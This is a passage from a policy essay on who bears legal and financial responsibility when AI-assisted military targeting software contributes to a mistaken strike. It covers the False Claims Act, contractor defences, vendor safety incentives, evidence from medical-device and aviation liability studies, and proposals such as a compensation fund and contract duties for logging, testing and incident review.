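A vendor can also owe the government money under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Knowledge includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake about accuracy.

Suppose a developer sells the Pentagon a summarising tool for $30 million and reports that it leaves out an important fact in one of every 1,000 files, although the developer's own tests found an omission in one of every 50. If the tool was really worth $18 million, the government lost $12 million and could recover three times that, $36 million, plus penalties. An employee who revealed the fraud and sued on the government's behalf could receive 15% to 30% of the recovery.

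In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million to settle allegations that it had sold video surveillance software with known security flaws to federal and state agencies, including branches of the military. No one had to prove that a hacker had exploited the flaws. Similarly, the government could sue an AI vendor for overstating a model's accuracy even if the model had never contributed to a mistaken strike.

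The false statement must be *material*, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. If the Pentagon learned the true omission rate during an exercise and kept paying for the tool, the vendor could argue that the rate was not material. The same evidence would help the vendor's *Boyle* defence against the families, so a vendor that tells the Pentagon about its bad test results helps protect itself against both the government's claims and theirs.

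If its senior executives hide them, even an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 is unlikely to help with the government's claim, because the standard clause excludes bad faith.

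## Whether the rules leave vendors a reason to invest in safety

The False Claims Act punishes a vendor that lies about its error rate, but a vendor that honestly reports a bad rate owes nothing under the Act. Any incentive to lower the rate must therefore come from elsewhere. In most industries, tort law provides part of that incentive. A carmaker that expects to pay for injuries caused by its brakes will keep improving them until another dollar of work saves less than a dollar in injury costs.

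This may not work for targeting software. The people most likely to die because of a defect live in countries that the United States is bombing. To collect anything from a vendor, their families would have to find an American lawyer, prove what happened inside a classified system and overcome the combat defence. A vendor that does not expect to pay for the harm can leave it out of its budget, so a safety measure that would save many lives can look like a waste of money. Economists call this kind of uncompensated harm to outsiders an *externality*.

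### Crootof's claim that contractors are indemnified

Crootof, the law professor who proposed war torts, made a strong version of this argument on 23 April 2026, the day after the Supreme Court decided *Hencely*. She wrote that military contractors are "indemnified from product liability", and that taxpayers, American troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects instead.

No general rule requires the government to cover a contractor's losses. Coverage depends on the terms of each contract, and there is no public sign that Palantir or Anthropic has an indemnity for targeting errors.

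Crootof may have meant that contractors are immune from product liability suits, which is closer to the truth but still too broad. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that under *Boyle* "many suits are not preempted", including most suits over stock products. It added that Congress can expressly protect contractors, as it did for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests. Congress has passed nothing similar for targeting software. 3M's settlement of about $6 billion over its earplugs would also be hard to explain if contractors were immune.

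But 3M was paying American service members. For a foreign family whose house was hit by an American missile, Crootof is wrong about the law but nearly right about the outcome. In *Koohi*, the closest precedent, the relatives of the airliner's passengers got nothing from the makers of Aegis. A sensible vendor would plan for a small but nonzero chance of having to pay such a family.

### A safety programme that the vendor does not buy

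An example with assumed figures shows how much it matters if a vendor has only a small chance of paying for harm. Suppose a vendor's software has a 2% chance each year of causing a mistaken strike that does $300 million of harm. A safety programme costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. It would prevent an average of $3 million of harm a year (1% of $300 million), leaving society $1 million a year better off.

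The vendor counts only the harm it would have to pay for. If it would have to pay in 5% of cases, the programme saves it 5% of $3 million, or $150,000 a year. That is less than the programme's $2 million cost, so the vendor does not buy it and the risk stays at 2%.

The $2 million programme would pay for itself only if the vendor had at least a two-thirds chance of having to pay the $3 million. Any vendor's lawyer would put the chance of paying a family in Iran far lower.

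With a 5% chance of paying for a harm, the vendor would still invest in any safety measure that costs less than a twentieth of the harm it prevents. Showing the date of the newest image on Maven's approval screen might take an engineer a few weeks, and could easily fall below that limit. Thousands of hours of testing with real officers under time pressure probably would not. Weak liability therefore most discourages expensive safety work, which is often the kind that finds problems nobody had thought of.

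### Losing the next contract

Vendors also have to think about future sales. Despite the remark about indemnity, Crootof argues that military contractors make dependable products because they want to win more contracts.

Suppose the vendor in the example has a 50% chance of losing a $200 million contract after a mistaken strike. The programme lowers the annual chance of such a strike by one percentage point, so it protects an average of $1 million of business a year. It also saves the vendor an average of $150,000 a year in damages, but the total gain of $1.15 million is still less than the programme costs. If the vendor were certain to lose the contract after a strike, it would gain $2.15 million and would buy the programme. The vendor would break even if the chance of losing the contract after a strike were 92.5%.

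Even these figures overstate the vendor's gain, because a vendor that loses a $200 million contract also stops paying for the staff and computers needed to perform it. If the contract would have earned $40 million in profit, being certain to lose it adds only $400,000 to the vendor's gain, for a total of $550,000. But a vendor with many military contracts could lose much more than one of them. If $1 billion in future profits were at stake and the chance of losing them was 50%, the vendor would gain more than $5 million a year from the programme and would willingly buy it.

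The argument that vendors will invest in safety to win repeat business depends on how the Pentagon reacts to a failure. To punish the vendor, officials would have to find out that the software had contributed to the strike, and then blame the software more than their own records. They would also need another supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, but replacing Maven would be much harder because it connects scores of data sources and trained users across the military.

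Officials would also have to care more about accuracy than speed. They have some reason to, since a missile that hits a school has not hit a military target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

But a customer in a hurry may prefer the less safe product. Suppose the safety programme adds a check that slows each approval, which annoys officials and raises the yearly chance of losing the $200 million contract by one percentage point. That costs the vendor an average of $2 million a year. Assuming a mistaken strike would certainly end the contract, the programme saves the vendor $2.15 million, so the added risk cancels nearly all of the saving. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, said that militaries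 rarely ask for features that protect civilians. A vendor that adds them anyway may spend money on features that make its product less attractive to buyers.

The public, the vendor's employees and its other customers may react even if the Pentagon does not. Google originally won the contract for Project Maven, from which the current system grew, but later left the project, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). Its employees had protested against the work. This shows that concern for reputation can influence a large company, but Google's departure did not make the software any safer. Google's models are now reportedly among those that replaced Claude.

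### Civilian customers of the same model

A developer's best reason to improve a model may come from its civilian business. Anthropic also sells Claude to hospitals and banks, whose patients and customers can sue much more easily than a family in Minab. If Claude leaves a drug allergy out of a medical summary and the patient dies, nobody can argue that the death arose from combat. Training the model to omit fewer facts for hospitals may also make it more reliable for an analyst reading a target file.

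If the $2 million programme in the example also saved the developer $1.9 million a year in damages paid to civilian users, the extra $150,000 from military cases would be enough to justify it. The military would then get a safer model largely because civilian users can sue.

Civilian demand gives developers a reason to fix a weakness that affects military users only when civilian users share it. A developer could make its model excellent at reading medical records without learning whether the model would miss a note saying that a barracks has become a school. Shoker and Dorsey found that the leading companies' safety tests leave out military decision support, which suggests that the civilian market has not filled this gap. The versions that developers make for national security customers may also behave differently from the commercial ones.

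The civilian market gives Palantir less reason to make its part of the system safe. The company has many commercial customers, but they don't use the screen for approving missile targets. Lawsuits by civilians may therefore reduce some model errors but do little about integration errors or officers who approve targets without checking them.

### Warning the Pentagon, and not looking

*Boyle* gives a vendor a reason to tell the Pentagon about the dangers it knows of, because it loses the defence if it conceals them. But warning officials about a flaw is usually cheaper than fixing it, and if they knowingly accept the flaw, the defence may protect the vendor when the flaw kills someone. The warning could still save lives if officials respond by adding a check, but if they do nothing, the software is no safer.

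The duty also covers only dangers the vendor actually knows about. Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that the *Boyle* defence applies to any defect, however blatant or easily fixed, "so long as the contractor missed it" and the government approved a precise enough specification.

A vendor could therefore be better off not testing. Suppose that a test costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing a serious flaw that the vendor cannot fix quickly. Suppose also that the Pentagon would cancel the contract in a quarter of the cases where it heard about such a flaw, costing the vendor $40 million in profit. Testing would then cost the vendor an average of $3.2 million, including $3 million in lost profit. Even if the test led to a change that halved the risk of a mistaken strike, the vendor would save only $150,000 a year in damages.

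These figures are also assumed, and a vendor that expected to find only flaws it could repair would have much less to fear from testing. Not testing also carries legal risk, because if the *Boyle* defense fails for lack of an approved, precise specification, the decision not to test becomes evidence of negligence. But the families' suit would first have to survive long enough for a court to consider that evidence.

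In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority considered a rule that would have rewarded contractors more for knowing about risks. A contractor that had played a real part in the design would have kept its protection only if it had told the government about the risks and about any alternative designs it reasonably knew of, and the government had clearly chosen to go ahead. The Court said this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but rejected it, partly because putting contractors at risk unless they identified every defect would discourage them from helping with designs. That concern is more convincing for a helicopter hatch, which a Navy engineer can inspect, than for a language model that only its developer can examine closely.

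A developer that cannot see what its model does on a classified network could make anonymised error reports a condition of sale, but under the current rules it would gain little legally by doing so.

### Whether the government would pay anyway

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Boyle* also gave an economic reason not to hold contractors liable for designs the government had ordered. A contractor facing such liability under state law would either refuse to build the design or raise its price. The majority expected contractors to pass the cost of judgments on to the United States "substantially if not totally". Congress had decided that the government should not pay damages for such design choices, so the majority saw little point in making the government pay them through higher prices.

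Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that, after *Hencely*, defence contractors were likely to reconsider how they price contracts. A summary by the law firm Bracewell (2026) suggests that they may want to include the cost of liability in future contracts or insurance policies.

But a higher price does not remove the vendor's reason to be careful. Suppose, in the example, that two vendors compete for a fixed-price contract and each must pay for all the harm it causes. The careless vendor expects to pay $6 million a year in damages. The careful one expects to pay $3 million in damages and $2 million for the safety programme, so it can bid $1 million less and win. The Pentagon pays for the harm through the price, but it pays less if it chooses the safer product.

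If the vendors expect to pay in only 5% of cases, the result reverses. The careless vendor's expected damages are $300,000, while the careful vendor's expected damages and safety programme total $2.15 million. The careful vendor has to charge $1.85 million more, and a Pentagon buyer who looks mainly at price will choose the careless vendor.

The argument from *Boyle* is stronger when the contract reimburses the vendor's costs. Biagini writes that under most such contracts, the government must reimburse the contractor for liabilities to third parties that its insurance does not cover, as long as Congress has provided the money. This applies even if the contractor was negligent, but not if its directors, officers or managers acted in bad faith. A vendor with such a contract has little financial reason to be careful, because it gets its money back whether or not it was careful. The same is true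 of a vendor with no serious competitor, which can charge more.

The argument is also stronger if the Pentagon chose an uncluttered screen to save time, because a judgment against Palantir would then in effect charge the government for its own decision. It is weaker if nobody in the Pentagon knew that the screen hid warnings, because there was then no government decision to protect. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1937 case in which it had let a state tax a federal contractor even though the tax would increase the government's costs. Higher government costs are therefore not enough by themselves to displace state law.

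### Whether the military can control the risk better

Another reply is that lawmakers should not worry much about vendors, because the military can prevent most mistaken strikes more easily than vendors can. Crootof argues that private companies should not have to guard against the misuse of military AI, and that the main problem is how the Pentagon selects targets. Economists often argue similarly that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

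This argument is plainly right about stale government data. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have corrected its entry for the Minab school in minutes, whereas Palantir would have had to build a system for checking the agency's records. The military also decides how long an officer spends on each target, and it can add a check to every strike without asking a vendor.

Its weakness is that the military does not pay damages either. A standard economic model of accidents assumes that a product's maker and user divide the loss between them. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a model of this kind for aircraft. If the maker bears 60% of the loss and the pilot 40%, each has too little reason to be careful, because the other gets part of the benefit, but together they bear the whole loss. In the targeting example, the vendor expects to bear 5% of the loss,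 the military bears little or none, and the families, who have no control over the risk, bear the rest.

The Pentagon can choose to be careful without the threat of damages, and for a while it did. Crootof describes a programme, begun in 2022, that employed about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and included plans to use AI for that purpose. The department later eliminated the positions. A vendor that had relied on those people to catch its software's mistakes would then have had a reason to do more itself, but no tort rule likely to be enforced would have required it to.

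### Evidence from medical devices and aircraft

Economists have studied the effects of liability in civilian industries where companies' exposure to lawsuits changed. They cannot run an experiment that varies the liability of a military vendor such as Palantir from one war to the next.

The best evidence that lawsuits improve products comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2026, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. In product categories where a company faced mass litigation at some point, it applied to sell something new in about 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that rate fell by about 40%.

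Applications recovered after the cases ended, and companies did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents. The temporary drop in applications could have harmed safety, since new products are often safer than old ones, but regulators received fewer reports of deaths and injuries for devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation. Serious harm also made up a smaller share of the reports. The economists did not know how often doctors had used each device, so some of the fall could mean that doctors used the newer ones less. But patents related to safety rose during litigation, which makes the improvement more believable.

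Another finding in the study applies more directly to classified software. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept about 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database it did not disclose to the public. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports of problems accumulated, but hidden reports did not make them more likely. Plaintiffs' lawyers cannot sue over problems they do not know about. If the same is true of targeting software, classification alone would greatly weaken the effect of liability, whatever the courts decide about preemption.

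Liability can also drive suppliers away, as it did with materials for medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the main maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Other suppliers became afraid to sell to implant makers. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents for implants other than the types at the centre of the lawsuits fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. DuPont and the other suppliers did not cut back their own innovation, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

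Like DuPont, a language model developer sells a general-purpose product to many industries, and an integrator builds that product into something more dangerous. If a developer expected $6 million a year in damages from a military contract that earned it $4 million, it might give up the contract. Buying the safety programme would not help, because the programme and the remaining damages would together cost $5 million, still more than the contract would earn. The economists named AI as a field where this could happen, but they were worried about products that never reached patients. Whether the public loses when a developer leaves military targeting depends on who replaces it, and the Pentagon quickly found other developers when it dropped Anthropic.

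Small aircraft provide the most direct test of removing liability. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. The makers had designed the older planes long before the law changed, so any sudden change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots. The yearly chance of an accident was about 0.7%, and it fell by about 11% for planes whose makers were now protected from most suits. The drop was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the law passed. As a check, the economists reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no effect, as expected. Tabarrok later gave the published estimate as 13.6%, in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

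Plane owners who could no longer sue seem to have become more careful. They flew less at night, had their planes inspected more often and filed more flight plans. Most of the improvement was in minor accidents, and the study found no drop in serious ones.

This result applies poorly to targeting software, although a vendor might cite it to argue that protecting vendors from lawsuits makes their customers more careful. Pilots who lose the right to sue still risk their own lives when they fly. An officer who approves a target in Iran is not in the building, and never had a right to sue Palantir for the deaths of the people inside. Soldiers who rely on the software to avoid friendly fire are more like the pilots. Helland and Tabarrok doubted that their result would apply to other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

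High liability may also have made flying more dangerous by discouraging pilots from replacing old planes. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability costs in the industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. The Pentagon's target database dates from the 1980s, and if liability made replacements much more expensive, the military might likewise keep its old systems longer. However, the Pentagon has far more money than a private pilot, and liability did not cause the delays that put its new database years behind schedule.

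The studies give some support to making vendors liable, but they also suggest that a developer facing very large claims might leave the market before making its product safer. None of them covered AI companies or victims who had almost no chance of collecting. The device companies could expect to pay something, since most of the lawsuits ended in settlements. A vendor has much less reason to respond as those companies did if a foreign family will probably never manage to sue it.

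### What vendors have done since Minab

Palantir's first public statements after the Minab strike gave no sign that it was worried about lawsuits. On 12 March, less than two weeks after the strike, 24/7 Wall St. quoted Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying that America could now "target more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". By 11 March, the Washington Post had reported that an error on the target list was the likely cause of the strike. Karp's statement was a sales pitch and is weak evidence about what Palantir's engineers were doing. But a company that expected to defend Maven's accuracy to a jury would normally have been more careful.

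Janes, a defence publisher, understood from Palantir representatives in May that parts of the company's system could become even more automatic, to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier had approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, said that a human remained involved but that the system could adapt to what the military required. Adapting to a customer's requirements is reasonable, and it also puts a vendor in the best legal position, because a feature the military asked for is much easier to defend under *Boyle*.

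Lawyers have been giving contractors similar advice since *Hencely*. Robert Wagman of Bracewell said that a contractor that takes a shortcut should make sure it can prove the government directed it to. A vendor that follows this advice may keep better records of who chose each feature without improving the features themselves.

Anthropic's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons looks more like an investment in safety, but it came before the strike, and tort law probably had little to do with it. Crootof treats the warning as an exception, because contractors normally have every reason to praise their products. Other developers will have noticed that Anthropic lost its place in Maven over a contract term, while Palantir, months after a strike that investigators reportedly blamed on over-reliance on its system, was still describing which models the Pentagon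 used. If insisting on limits makes a vendor more likely to lose a contract and a mistaken strike hardly does, repeat business will not produce the incentive that Crootof describes.

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported on 18 November that Palantir was now emphasising civilian protection, and linked the change to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The timing, about two weeks after the midterm elections, suggests that Palantir was thinking more about Congress than about the courts. Pressure from Congress could still be a useful incentive, because Congress controls the Pentagon's budget and can ask questions that the state secrets privilege would keep out of a trial. It is too early to tell whether the product has also changed. The clearest sign would be a version of Maven that keeps a building off a strike list until somebody has looked at a recent picture of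 it.

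## Ways to change who is responsible

Congress could settle much of this by statute. In *Hencely*, Justice Thomas wrote that an injury in a foreign war zone "perhaps makes this a good case for Congress to intervene". In August, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) listed ways to do so. Congress could protect contractors again, write *Hencely*'s limit into law, protect contractors only when they follow specific government commands, or stop the combatant-activities exception from protecting them at all. It could also leave the law to the courts. The list names no pending bill.

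Two other ideas are a government compensation fund and immunity that a vendor must earn through testing. The Pentagon and its vendors could also divide responsibility by contract, without waiting for Congress.

| Proposal | Are injured people paid? | Does the vendor gain a reason for care? | Does the military? | Can it work with secret evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore immunity | No | No, it loses one | No | Yes, because there is no trial |
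| Confirm *Hencely* | Rarely | Some | Very little | Not without new court procedures |
| Conditional immunity | Not if the vendor complies | Yes, if the immunity is worth having | Some | Mostly |
| Compensation fund | Yes | Yes, if the fund can recover money from vendors | Yes, if the military's own budget pays | Yes |
| Contract terms | Not by themselves | Yes, if someone enforces them | Some | Yes, with cleared reviewers |

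### Restoring immunity

The simplest bill would adopt the rule the federal government proposed in *Hencely*. It would bar a suit whenever the claim grew out of combat and the contractor was doing work that its contract covered.

The best argument for contractor immunity is in Justice Alito's dissent. Citing a brief by retired senior officers, he warned that a contractor facing lawsuits would have to weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might say years later. If a commander under rocket fire asks a Palantir engineer to switch off a slow check, the engineer should not have to consult a lawyer first. Immunity would also keep military secrets out of court, since the case would end before anyone asked for evidence.

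The main objection is that the rule would protect a contractor that had disobeyed the military. The rule would also stop injured American soldiers from suing contractors, which is their last legal claim because they cannot sue the government. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large veterans' group, applauded *Hencely* for restoring that claim (VFW, 2026), so a bill to reverse the decision would face opponents with far more influence in Congress than Iranian families have.

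The law on atomic weapons tests that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Hencely* turns a suit against the contractor into a suit against the United States under the FTCA. This can unfairly leave plaintiffs without compensation when the government invokes an exception, as it did successfully in a 1987 appeal over the tests. Three years later, Congress created a fund that paid $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers. Under a similar law for targeting software, the Minab families would face the FTCA's exception for claims arising in a foreign country, so the law would need to include a fund from the start.

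### Writing *Hencely* into law

A statute confirming *Hencely* would let a suit go ahead if the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group that filed a brief in the case, argued that such claims do not conflict with the combatant-activities exception because they do not challenge the military's own actions or decisions. The rule would pose little risk to a contractor that does what it promised.

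But copying the Court's words into a statute would not help the Minab families much. The vendor would still argue the challenged action was the strike, which the military plainly authorised, and cite *Koohi*. A useful statute would have to add that a defect does not become the military's own decision merely because an officer later relied on the product to use force. It could keep the protection for defects that officials knowingly accepted.

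Even with that sentence, most families would lose their cases for lack of evidence. Congress could help by borrowing from the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges in criminal cases substitute unclassified summaries for classified documents. A summary might state that Maven held a warning about the record's age and did not display it, without revealing where the intelligence came from. Judges would still have to dismiss some cases because no safe summary could prove the claim.

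The strongest objection is that the military would be an *empty chair*, lawyers' term for a wrongdoer who is absent from the trial. Congress could spare the vendor from paying the military's share of the damages, but a jury would then have to decide how large that share is, and Alito wanted to keep that inquiry out of court.

### Immunity that a vendor has to earn

Under *Boyle*, a vendor gains an advantage by not testing its product. Conditional immunity would remove that advantage by protecting a vendor only if it let an independent laboratory test the product in realistic conditions, gave the government every result, and repeated the tests after each significant update.

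Shoker and Dorsey want proof before deployment that a targeting system can operate within the law, and they want the tests to cover the model, screen, officers and time pressure together. Some of the groundwork exists in last year's defence authorisation act, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence.

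Supporters can say that, in return for the immunity, the public gets laboratory testing that can find flaws before commanders encounter them in the field. Secrecy is also less of a problem, because testers with security clearances can examine a classified system before it hurts anyone.

Conditional immunity is worth only as much to a vendor as the liability it removes. In the earlier example, a vendor with a 5% chance of having to pay would not accept testing that costs it an average of $3.2 million to avoid $300,000 a year in damages. With a 60% chance of having to pay, the immunity would be worth $3.6 million a year, and the vendor would probably accept the testing. Conditional immunity therefore works only if vendors face a serious threat of liability, such as under the stronger version of the *Hencely* statute. Alternatively, the Pentagon could refuse to buy untested products.

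The families of people killed by a well-tested product would also get nothing. And the tests could become a formality, particularly if the Pentagon ran them. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

### A fund that pays first and assigns blame later

A compensation fund would pay families before anyone decided who was at fault. A family would show that a US strike had killed a civilian relative, and the fund would pay a fixed amount. A panel with security clearances would then examine the logs and decide whether a vendor should reimburse the fund for part of the payment.

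At $250,000 per death, close to the average in the airliner settlement, the fund would pay about $39 million for the 157 people Airwars identified at Minab. If the panel found Palantir 20% responsible, the company would owe the fund about $8 million.

A no-fault fund is the only one of the five proposals that would reliably pay people, and it would work despite secrecy because the family would never need the target file. Congress created a similar fund in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine market. It pays people for vaccine injuries out of a tax on each dose. Crootof's war torts and the war-hazards scheme that Donilon, Hathaway and Squires propose would also pay civilians without proof of fault.

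Whether a fund also made strikes safer would depend on where its money came from and what claim it had against vendors. Commanders would hardly notice if the Treasury paid from general revenue, so the money should come from the military's operating budget. The fund would also need its own statutory claim against vendors. If it took over the families' claims, as an insurer takes over a customer's, it would face *Boyle*, *Koohi* and every other defence that the families face now.

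Payment from the fund should not depend on whether AI was involved. A family whose child was killed because of a typing error has suffered the same loss, and requiring AI involvement would force families to prove what the software did before they could collect.

The biggest objection is political, because Congress would be voting to pay families in a country that American forces are bombing, and some claims would be false or impossible to check. The Pentagon spent none of its condolence budget in 2020, so a fund that officials were free to ignore might pay nobody. The panel would also have a conflict of interest if it answered to the Pentagon, because the military would save a dollar for every dollar the panel assigned to Palantir. Congress would have to appoint at least some of the panel's members from outside the Pentagon.

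### Whether liability would drive vendors away

Opponents of liability warn that commercial companies would stop selling to the military. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about a Senate proposal to restrict share buybacks by defence contractors in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It said companies would see "punitive strings attached" to defence work and some might leave. Liability for a bombed school would be a much greater burden than restrictions on buybacks. The lawsuits over medical implants showed that a supplier with many other customers may well withdraw.

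Vendors can charge for the risk, and the Pentagon can afford the higher price. If the vendor in the earlier example had to pay for all the harm its software caused, its expected damages would be $6 million a year. That would add 15% to the price of a five-year, $200 million contract, or 12.5% if the vendor bought the safety programme.

Vendors can charge enough to cover an average loss, but a single $300 million judgment could still bankrupt a small developer, and the usual insurance policy excludes war. Congress could address this by making the vendor pay the first part of any loss, perhaps $20 million, and having the government pay anything above that. The vendor would still have a reason to be careful about small and medium-sized failures, but less reason to prevent the very worst ones.

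There is little direct evidence either way. Fluor was still working at Bagram eight years after the Pentagon's 2008 warning about liability, but courts had started to protect contractors in the meantime, so Fluor may not have taken the warning seriously.

### What Congress is considering

The bills now before Congress regulate how the military uses AI, but none of the provisions that Just Security describes would establish who pays for any resulting harm.

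The proposals to change who is responsible are mostly in the two versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require realistic testing, training for operators to question and override the software, and a repository of failures.

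The House version would require a programme for reporting AI incidents and extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software used for "target development". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this extension a big change. An amendment listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* would have the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its reports on that policy where practicable.

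In October, the two chambers were still reconciling their versions. A compromise usually passes in December or January. Putting these duties in a statute matters because a president can rewrite a directive. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the current directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

These provisions could produce the evidence that a fund or a court would need, but they could also help vendors. Section 1653 of the Senate bill calls for regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command, and Palantir would surely cite those regulations to argue that a strike was the military's own decision.

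### A contract schedule for targeting software

The Pentagon could attach a schedule of duties to its contracts without a new law. The time limits and other figures in this outline are suggestions.

| Duty | Developer | Integrator | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records the model version, the documents it read and what it wrote | Records what the screen showed, how long the officer viewed it and any override | Keeps all logs for ten years and freezes them after a suspected targeting harm |
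| Testing | Measures how often each version omits a protected site from a summary | Plants errors in exercises and measures how many officers catch them | Supplies realistic files, pays an independent laboratory and names the official who accepts the results |
| Warning | Reports new failures to the integrator and the Pentagon within ten days | Shows the age of each record and holds any building without an image from the past year | Sends analysts' corrections to the target database within seven days and records the reason for each override |
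| Incident review | Provides cleared engineers within 72 hours of a request | Delivers the logs within 72 hours and suspends the suspect feature | Notifies both vendors within 72 hours and publishes an unclassified finding within 180 days |

The suspension duty is adapted from Brian Hudson's essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Software companies often stop new releases once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. Hudson wants credible evidence of grave civilian harm to trigger a similar pause in comparable missions, followed by an independent review. For the logs, CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recommends records that outsiders can use to trace responsibility, because internal record-keeping alone is not enough.

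A final clause would assign responsibility for the four faults. The military would be responsible for stale data, and for unchecked reliance unless the integrator had hidden or ignored bad results from the planted-error tests. The developer would be responsible for model error above the rate the named official had accepted. If a government agency had produced the model, the military would be responsible for that error instead. The integrator would be responsible for integration error unless an official had chosen the design in writing.

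The clause could not get around the Antideficiency Act or bind the families, but the schedule would affect their suits against vendors. Duane Morris, a law firm, warns that after *Hencely* a contractor that violates a safety plan written into its contract may have no preemption defence under *Boyle*. A vendor that kept its promises would have a stronger defence.

The main objection to requiring specific promises from vendors is that vendors will resist any that plaintiffs can use against them. The Pentagon may not insist on these promises either, because they would slow its officers down and create a record of their mistakes.

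### How the schedule would have worked at Minab

If the schedule had been in force when the military connected Maven to its target records, the military would have had to send the analyst's 2019 note to the target database as part of clearing the backlog of old corrections. If it had done so, the school would probably have come off the list years before the war.

Even if the note had still gone missing, Maven would have held the building for review in February 2026 because its image was years old. An officer would have had to open a recent picture, which would have shown the fence and the playground. By the earlier estimate, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 buildings this way in about a working day, before the war began.

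The commanders might have overridden the hold, just as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. If they were in a hurry, they might have given the same one-line reason for overriding hundreds of holds. The schedule could not have stopped them, but the log would have contained their names and the reason they gave.

After the strike, the logs would have shown within days whether a language model had read the school's file and, if so, which one. Just Security reports that a Pentagon official said in a sworn court declaration in June that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. If neither Claude nor Grok had read the file, both developers could have been ruled out in the first week of March, and Amodei would not have been saying in June that he did not know.

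The public finding would have been due by 27 August. On the facts reported so far, it would have held the military responsible for the stale record and the bypassed warnings. Palantir's share of the responsibility would have depended on whether Maven had received those warnings and displayed them. The families would still have needed a compensation fund to pay them.
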